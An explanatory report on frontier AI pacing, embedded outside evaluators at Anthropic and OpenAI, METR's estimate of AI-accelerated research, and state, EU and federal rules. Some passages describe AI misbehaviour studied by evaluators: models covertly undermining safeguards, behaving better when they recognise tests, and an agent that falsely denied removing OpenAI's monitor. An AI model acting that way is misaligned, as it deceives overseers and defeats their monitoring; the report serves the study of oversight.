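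In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), the blogger cited earlier as thezvi, makes a broader criticism of Amodei's "Race to the Top", the theory that Anthropic can lead its competitors to adopt better safety practices by setting an example. Amodei admits that this works best if Anthropic is ahead, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz considers Anthropic's safety standards badly inadequate, so he does not think the example is worth the acceleration.

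Anthropic can also reverse these measures easily. In February, it replaced an earlier promise to pause. Häggström complains that Amodei would not adopt the longer wait unilaterally, which implies that even the present measures may depend on what competitors do.

The main reply is that the measures are costly enough to suggest sincerity. Another commenter argued that a mostly fake pause would squander the trust Anthropic has earned for very little gain, unless superintelligence was only a few months away. That exception may apply before long. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive during 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. Developers will be more tempted to break their promises as that point approaches.

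How much Anthropic gives up by delaying depends partly on whose estimate of the delay's effect is right. If the delay sets Anthropic's research back by only two or three days, it does little to slow progress and is weak evidence of sincerity. The transfer of staff is better evidence, because it takes skilled people away from the work that keeps Anthropic ahead. It would also be hard to fake, since more than 100 employees and their former teams know whether it happened.

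### How OpenAI responded

Anthropic's defenders also hope that the delay will set a precedent. Amodei says he asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that after a few such conversations those companies take much more interest in the practice. But OpenAI had already paused its own training in August and September.

One commenter judged that OpenAI's safety problems that autumn had slowed it by about as much as Anthropic planned to slow itself. If that is right, neither company gained much of an advantage over the other, even though they had no agreement to slow down. Anthropic's delay would then put it at less of a disadvantage, at least against OpenAI, than Amodei's comparison with a lead of a few months implies.

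OpenAI answered within hours with *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. It calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman added on X that these limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safety measures. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports OpenAI's proposals but no matching delay. *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) calls it absurd that the head of one of the largest AI companies worries about the speed of AI as if he could do nothing about it.

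The most recent exchange was about how to measure progress. In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that each company commit to limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published the company's own record of pretraining loss and said he was eager to work on shared measures, but he saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such a limit as one part of a slowdown but warn that a company could train a very capable model that still scored badly on the measure.

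## Outside evaluators inside the company: METR at Anthropic and the first assessments at OpenAI

To check any limits that Anthropic and OpenAI might agree on, someone would need training plans, job records and test results that only the companies hold. In his first essay on pacing, in September 2026, Amodei proposed that each frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The team would verify that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of finished models and of the processes that train them.

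This was the first step of a three-step plan. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. In the third, their governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei did not insist on that order, but he called embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any promise about pace. Competitors that would never show one another their training records might show them to a third party they all trust.

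Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

### The terms at Anthropic

On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give METR employee-like access. METR's six-person team works on company hardware at desks in Anthropic's offices and can use internal tools almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

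Anthropic says it wants to be accountable to the public but cannot publish everything relevant to safety. Some of it would help attackers, and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. The evaluators are supposed to see this information anyway and publish reasoned conclusions.

Anthropic wants evaluators who hold no shares in the company and do not depend on it. METR takes no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models for its largest assessment so far. It can afford to refuse payment because it has donors, who committed around $71 million in the six months to August, according to METR's *Updates*.

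Accenture, by contrast, is paid by Anthropic, although Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. If Accenture hopes for more work from Anthropic, it has a reason to go easy on the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) reports that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up such evaluation.

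According to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic has no veto over METR's conclusions. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, including evidence, from the reports that METR published on 5 November. METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the redacted information.

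These two rights could conflict. If METR found that Anthropic had secretly started its postponed training run in December, Anthropic could not veto the conclusion that it had broken a promise, but it could redact non-public information, and the entire finding would be non-public.

### Eleven weeks of internal data

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic's duty to delay a model now depends partly on how large that speedup is.

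Between 12 August and 29 October, METR devoted the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time staff to the assessment and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff time adds up to roughly half a year's work for one person.

Nine of the eleven weeks fell before the October announcement, so the assessment only partly tests the new terms. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic did supply benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, figures on pretraining, reinforcement learning and training compute, headcounts, staff surveys, and forecasts of how a future model would perform.

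METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI. A single benchmark cannot track progress for long, because new models soon get nearly every question right. Such an index combines many benchmarks, estimating the difficulty of each benchmark and the capability of each model that best fit all the scores. It can therefore compare old and new models even if they were tested on different benchmarks.

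METR estimates that Anthropic's scores on the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before. For example, if the scores had been rising by 10 points a year, they would now be rising by 19.

| Estimate of the speed-up | Result |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
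| Analysis that includes all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty within one method. The range across methods casts more doubt on the conclusion, because a speed-up of 1.1 would be negligible.

METR offers two explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the competitors' scores misleading. The public data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

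Access to unreleased models mattered here because their scores make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise improved at its old pace. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from public models alone. The internal models' scores also raised the estimate to 1.9, from the figure of about 1.7 that Anthropic had published with one of its Haiku models.

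All these figures are for well-specified tasks, where a computer or an examiner can check the answer. Progress may be slower on vaguer work, such as choosing which research project to pursue.

### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and calls this judgement substantially uncertain. Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

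The share matters because one of Anthropic's tests for a highly capable model is whether AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If the pace has doubled from 10 points a year to 20, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 10, the pace without AI would have been 12. AI has then multiplied the pace by about 1.7, which is short of a doubling. If the pace has instead tripled to 30 points, the same 80% means that AI has multiplied it by about 2.1. METR would not be surprised by either pace, so its figures are consistent with AI meeting the test or falling short of it.

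In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) takes the firmer view that METR's findings suggest Anthropic has already crossed the policy's threshold. Cotra works at METR and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, but took no part in this assessment and has not seen the private version. Anthropic wrote in a stock market filing that same week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

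METR measured against the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025, which may differ from the baseline in the policy. The threshold is further away than Cotra thinks if Anthropic's fastest stretch before AI helped was quicker than that average, and closer if AI was already helping during those months.

Cotra also calculates how much more productive Anthropic's researchers must have become. Capabilities grow through more training compute and better methods, and researchers affect only the methods. If compute supplies 40 of every 100 units of progress in an ordinary year and methods supply the other 60, doubling the total without extra compute requires methods to supply 160 units, about 2.7 times as much as before.

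Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. In Cotra's simple model, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of research labour if computing power for experiments stays fixed. To discover methods 2.7 times as fast, Anthropic would need the equivalent of about seven times as much labour. Cotra gives a range of four to nine times, but raises her estimate to about ten because the easiest discoveries come first.

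She calls this estimate very uncertain. It is surprisingly close to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report, but METR found in earlier research that people answer such surveys unreliably.

### What the private risk report contained

On the same day, METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which shows more directly what an outsider can learn from access. The evaluators examined the public argument after reading the private version and much of the data behind it.

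In August, Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research considerably, though it had not yet doubled the pace. The company was less definite in the private version of its report, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97.

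The public sentence was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But nobody can measure the pace of research that precisely, and METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

Readers of the public version could not have reached that second conclusion. Anthropic left out the uncertainty that mattered for its own rules, because its duty to delay can apply only to highly capable models. Even if the models had met that threshold, Anthropic would not automatically have had to delay, since it would still have had to consider its competitors.

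METR's earlier reviews relied more on documents. In May, METR (2026) published its opinion of the same section in Anthropic's February risk report, where the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Part of the evidence was a survey of staff who used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the danger that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

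METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for reasons that were not in the report. Better evidence had since come from METR's own tests and from the lack of any public sign that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field.

A careful outside reader can therefore find errors in a company's argument but cannot establish whether the company left out something important. Anthropic's February argument relied on internal tests, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and the survey. METR knew some of this evidence from other projects, but said in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* that it had not considered whether Anthropic was right to withhold the evidence from the public.

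### What Anthropic removed

METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk in November, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. According to Cotra, the missing material includes a wide range of other evidence for the acceleration and METR's reasons for attributing most of the acceleration to AI. Mowshowitz says the analysis of bottlenecks that might prevent research from speeding up further is also missing. METR reported that it had found no obvious bottlenecks.

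The public can therefore examine part of the case that Anthropic is moving faster, but hardly any of the case that AI is the cause, which is the claim that bears on recursive self-improvement.

Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a respectable reason, because a detailed account of what speeds up research would help competitors speed up theirs. It also suits Anthropic, which would want to keep such information secret even if it posed no danger. An outsider cannot tell which motive explains a particular deletion.

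METR listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and could not discuss, so readers at least know which kinds the report leaves out. Some deletions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked METR to remove.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that the private evidence makes a stronger case for acceleration than the published evidence does. If so, the redactions made METR's conclusions look weaker than they were, the opposite of what one would expect from a company hiding bad news. But METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it. Other experts might interpret the same evidence differently, but they currently cannot see it.

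Redaction had mattered less in METR's earlier work. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied drafts with and without its redactions, and METR judged the deletions justified on balance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and METR could state that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the exceptions it had marked. The evidence has become more sensitive as METR has moved from asking what models might do to asking how companies build them.

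A second evaluator could read the same private evidence under the same duty of confidentiality. If it independently reached the same conclusion, the public would rely less on METR's judgement alone. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena the full report, an idea he takes from the journalist Kelsey Piper.

### OpenAI's four pilots

OpenAI had begun to set out its own approach in September, when it published seven principles for outside assessors. One was that a company should have time to fix the problems assessors find before they publish them (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which attackers could exploit if they learned of them before the fix. It makes less sense for a finding that a company broke a promise, because the public has an interest in knowing about the breach even after the company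 has corrected it.

OpenAI named its first four assessors, including METR, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November. The other three are Apollo Research, which tests whether AI models scheme against the people who run them; Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models; and Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that investigates how models behave.

| Assessor | What it examines | What it can see | An important limit |
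|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models, training data and records of flagged behaviour | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| Goodfire | A training run, through the model's internal activity | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |
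| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Saved versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests capture faults such as deception | A handful of models with their raw chains of thought, and selected tests | It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

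Transluce has disclosed its conditions in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week visit starting in early December. OpenAI must approve the staff who take part. It pays for computing and provides devices and a temporary workspace, but pays no fee. Transluce can ask for more access during the visit, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish its requests and OpenAI's refusals. The OpenAI Foundation board's safety and security committee will receive the complete findings.

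The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious restriction. If Transluce had examined GPT-6.1 Astra under these terms, it could not have told the public how dishonest the model was, because OpenAI never released it. For the same reason, it could not have published results about the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The board committee would see such results, but it is part of OpenAI's own oversight.

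Apollo has a different rule for what employees tell it. Suppose an engineer says her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish this if OpenAI formally attests to it, or if Apollo finds independent evidence, such as a gap in the monitoring records. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, though this doesn't tell readers what the engineer said. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and honest mistakes, but it also gives the company influence over testimony about itself.

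NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that Apollo's staff may speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack. She said that colleagues "tell you what you're missing".

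The events before the Hugging Face attack support her view. The leaders who handled the July outage had not grasped the significance of what another team saw in late May. An assessor who could read internal messages might have connected the outage to what that team saw, while one who could speak only with approved staff would have had to know in advance which team to ask for.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It presents the pilots as part of what it promised under the White House Accord, in which companies pledged to work with outside evaluators.

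Altman's own pledge in September went further. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and Mowshowitz concludes that the whole programme falls short of the pledge, though he is glad OpenAI started it and thinks well of the assessors. OpenAI calls this a first phase and might still keep the pledge later. Outsiders can judge its progress better than they can judge most safety promises, because the assessors are allowed to describe the terms they work under.

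Goodfire's role is the least like an audit. Its main task is to help OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug a training run, although it will publish some of what it learns. This help may well make models safer, but it does not give the public an independent check. Mowshowitz compares the role to contract work and relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### The dispute over METR's independence

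METR has worked for both Anthropic and OpenAI without payment, but critics have long doubted that it is independent of the people it assesses. Holden Karnofsky, who helped shape both METR's early proposals and Anthropic's current policy, is married to Anthropic's president. One critic pointed out that in 2022 a foundation Karnofsky then co-led had apparently recommended about $1.5 million in grants to the organisation METR later split off from.

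Ties of this kind justify more scrutiny, but they are not evidence that METR went easy on Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic's February report did not support its own conclusion, and disputed the company's public account of its acceleration in August. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. Evaluators and employees who share the same assumptions may still overlook the same things, which would be harder to detect than leniency.

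METR also depends on companies for access, which may influence it more than old friendships do. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack admitted that fear of discouraging future invitations had affected some of their drafting decisions. Apollo's pilot lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks, so both have a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI in the hope of an extension. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more generous but also voluntary. A company could end access just when an evaluator had found something embarrassing, though it would have to explain why the evaluator had left.

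The teams are also small. Six people at Anthropic cannot follow everything its staff do, let alone everything its agents do. METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models to analyse data, so it relied partly on the company's own AI to assess the company. Someone at METR has previously argued that companies' willingness to share information limits outside evaluation more than METR's capacity does. That may have been true when companies shared little, but if several companies offered employee-like access at once, the shortage of evaluators would matter more.

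Evaluators can create security risks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached no sensitive information. Someone trying to steal a company's secrets may find it easier to target an outsider who has access to them. This is a good reason to make evaluators work on company hardware, but it does not explain why they should need permission to talk to an employee.

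Finally, METR has no power to punish Anthropic. If it found that Anthropic had used a new model for capabilities research during the 14-day wait, it could publish that conclusion, though the line between a conclusion and non-public information is unclear. It could not fine Anthropic or stop the research. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but those supervisors work for an authority that can fine a bank or order it to stop an activity.

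### Why testing finished models is not enough

Apollo Research argues that outside evaluators need to be embedded in a company for their tests to mean much. METR made the related point in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before anyone outside the company can use them.

*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out Apollo Research's plan to send six people to OpenAI to find out whether models try to undermine the safeguards on themselves or their successors. Outside evaluators who could test only the finished model would be able to answer only part of one of the team's four questions.

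| Question | Evidence that would help answer it |
|---|---|
| Does training reward a model for undermining its safeguards? | Training tasks, rewards and saved versions of the model |
| Can tests provoke a model into doing so? | The finished model, and preferably earlier versions |
| Has a model tried to do so in internal use? | Logs of what OpenAI's agents did |
| Would its reasoning give it away? | Raw chains of thought and the monitors that read them |

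Even the second question is difficult to answer from outside, because a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI showed that awareness of being evaluated affects models' behaviour. Two models could pass the same test with identical-looking answers, one because it has no inclination to cheat and the other because it has learned to recognise tests. An assessor with versions of the second model saved during training could check whether its cheating disappeared just as it began to mention tests in its chain of thought.

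The objections to METR and to OpenAI's terms are reasons to give evaluators longer contracts, freer contact with staff, funding that no single company controls, and an authority to report to, but they do not weaken this argument. An evaluator who sees part of a training run on restrictive terms, and may describe those terms, still knows more than one who receives only the finished model. If the company never releases a model, an outsider without such access cannot test it.

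## Disclosure, audit and licensing: what governments can check

METR and the other embedded evaluators see only what a developer agrees to show them. A government can demand documents, fine a company for lying and take a model off the market, as happened to Anthropic in June 2026. But most rules now in force cover models that a company releases or already uses, so officials learn little about training.

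### How SB 53 gives a promise legal force

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It places the heaviest duties on large frontier developers, defined as those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Under the text archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, their capability thresholds, how they protect unreleased weights and how they manage the risks of internal use.

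The duty to comply makes a company's voluntary promises legally binding. If its framework prohibits internal use of a model before outsiders have tested it, and staff use the model anyway, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

Companies have some control over which promises this covers. Anthropic, like OpenAI, has a separate document for legal purposes, the Frontier Compliance Framework it published in December 2025. A promise that appears only in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy may therefore not be enforceable.

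Vague wording protects companies too. In February 2026, Fortune reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for a model with High cyber capability. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously over long periods.

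A company can also rewrite its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. Suppose its framework forbids a training run until the weights are better protected. If the company deletes that rule on 1 March and starts the run on 2 March, it has not broken the framework, and the public may not learn of the change until 31 March. Starting the run before deleting the rule would break the framework, and a later rewrite would not undo the violation.

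SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and how a developer manages it. The ban could cover promises outside the framework. If Anthropic had announced it was delaying a pretraining run for security reasons when the run had already started, the announcement might have been illegal even though no framework required the delay. But the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so a company that sincerely announces a delay and later changes its mind has probably not broken it.

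### What reaches California's officials

A developer must publish a transparency report when it makes a new frontier model available to others. Large developers must include summaries of their risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. OpenAI did not have to publish such a report on GPT-6.1 Astra because it withheld the model.

A large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of the risks from using its models internally every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. In the documents it publishes, a developer can redact trade secrets and security information, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full text for five years.

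SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow enough that it excludes the theft of a frontier model's weights unless the theft results in death or bodily injury, or leads to a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.

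A developer must also report when a model deceives it to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. The case of the agent that falsely denied removing OpenAI's monitor in October might qualify. OpenAI would be the first to judge whether the risk had increased enough, and any report would be confidential. From January 2027, the state will publish anonymised annual totals.

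Employees may be a better source of information. SB 53 protects staff who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they tell the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a serious danger or a violation of the law. It does not protect disclosures to journalists. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the disclosure contributed to it, the company must prove that it would have acted the same way without the disclosure. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. Employees whom SB 53 does not cover can still use California's general whistleblower law.

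The definition of a frontier model may also be out of date. Kaplan wrote on 4 December that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic remains covered if it has trained even one larger model, but the required reports concern only models above that threshold. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions and consider whether outsiders can verify which models are covered.

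### New York's shorter deadline and Illinois's audits

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and uses the same size limits as SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the two laws require identical frameworks and transparency reports. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) sets out the main differences.

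| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer knows, or has good reason to believe, that it happened |
| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Registration | None | A statement of the company's identity and, if it is privately held, its main owners |
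| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Even $3 million is only 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company these penalties apply to. The new office's power to write rules may matter more than the fines. The office can require additional reports, so New York could ask for more information about training without passing another law.

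An earlier version of the RAISE Act went further, requiring an annual independent audit with a published summary and requiring developers to show state officials the unredacted safety protocol, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed that version in December 2025 but had already agreed on amendments with the legislature. She objected that the bill placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Wiley's summary of the final version, signed in March 2026, lists neither the audit nor any special protection for whistleblowers.

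Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, resembles the other two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who can examine training records could compare them with the company's framework without waiting for a whistleblower. But if auditors see only the documents a company selects, they may miss the same things METR's investigators nearly missed at OpenAI.

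### Europe's rules on development

The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk, and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses such a risk. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53, so the Act should cover many models that SB 53 leaves out. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, but it still has to meet the Act's requirements in some other way.

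Under the safety and security chapter, a company should continue to develop, release or use a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable by criteria it sets itself, as with the Seoul commitments. It must test the model at set points during development and monitor it after release. It must also give the Commission's AI Office a full framework and a report on each model, though the public may see only summaries.

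The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators. A company can do without them if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the company has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The deadline for reporting a serious incident ranges from two days, if it disrupts critical infrastructure, to 15 days. A company has five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

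The Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for these models since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can also order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw the model from the European market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither California nor the Commission is publicly known to have fined a frontier developer under these rules. New York and Illinois cannot yet enforce theirs. Private lawsuits may produce evidence sooner. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faces a class action in San Francisco under a California computer fraud law over the Hugging Face attack. If the case goes ahead, the plaintiffs could ask the court to make OpenAI hand over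 internal records.

### A voluntary federal system and a forced withdrawal

The US has no comparable federal law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most capable models before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, so a developer could decline to give access. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised companies to allow up to 30 days for government access when planning a launch.

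A White House official told Axios that the framework was ready by its deadline (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Outsiders cannot tell whether a company has followed rules that only the government and participating companies have seen.

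Ten days after the order, the government acted much more forcefully. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days after their launch. The models returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice.

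The withdrawal is the clearest case so far of a government making a frontier developer withhold a model. The government's action bound Anthropic immediately, which no safety framework had done. But it only restricted access to two finished models, and export controls do not require a company to tell the government what it is training.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the document urges companies to adopt internal controls, put a dedicated team in charge of them, have an outside auditor check them, and set up an independent board committee to oversee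 the work.

Trump called the one-page accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026: *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It has no legal force and names no auditors (Human Resources Director, 2026: *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too*), so a company could break its promise to appoint an auditor without breaking the law. The accord mentions possible future laws, and both Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg called it a start.

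### Would any of this expose a secret training run?

Suppose a large developer promises in its legal framework not to begin pretraining its next model until it can protect the weights from theft, then secretly starts the run without changing the framework.

| Instrument | What it could bring to light | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A breach reported by an employee | No duty to announce a training run |
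| RAISE Act | The same, plus whatever the new office decides to ask for | Registration identifies the company but not its runs |
| SB 315 | A breach found in an annual audit | No audits before 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | A model above 10^25 operations, before release | Models not intended for the European market |
| June 2026 order | Dangerous abilities in a model the company submits | Voluntary, and concerned with release |
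| Export controls | Nothing directly | No duty to report training |
| White House Accord | A breach found by a company's own auditor | No legal duty to appoint one |

In California, the secret run would violate SB 53, but the state would probably not know. The company does not have to publish a transparency report until it releases the model, and its summaries of internal use need not include a training schedule. New York requires large developers to file a disclosure statement before they develop a frontier model in the state, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. That statement would show that the company exists and who owns it, but not when it trains its models.

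If an employee reported the run, the Attorney General could sue and seek the job records in court. SB 53 can therefore help prove and punish a breach that someone has already noticed. The fine would be tiny compared with the cost of a frontier training run, but a finding that the company had lied could hurt it more, particularly if it had also misled investors.

The European rules come closest to revealing the run without a whistleblower. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10^25 operations. Companies usually know this before a large run begins because they have to reserve the computing power. The AI Office could then ask when training started and compare the answer with the promise. But the company might fail to notify the Commission, or claim that it has no plans to offer the model in Europe. Officials would then need some other sign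 of the run.

### Amodei's five principles

Amodei's proposals would fill part of this gap. In June 2026, Amodei compared frontier models to aircraft and called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with a government power to block the release of unsafe ones. By November he wanted that power to cover training and internal use as well. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out the five principles he proposed for a federal law:

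1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally. They would disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with regulators or independent evaluators.
2. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
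3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
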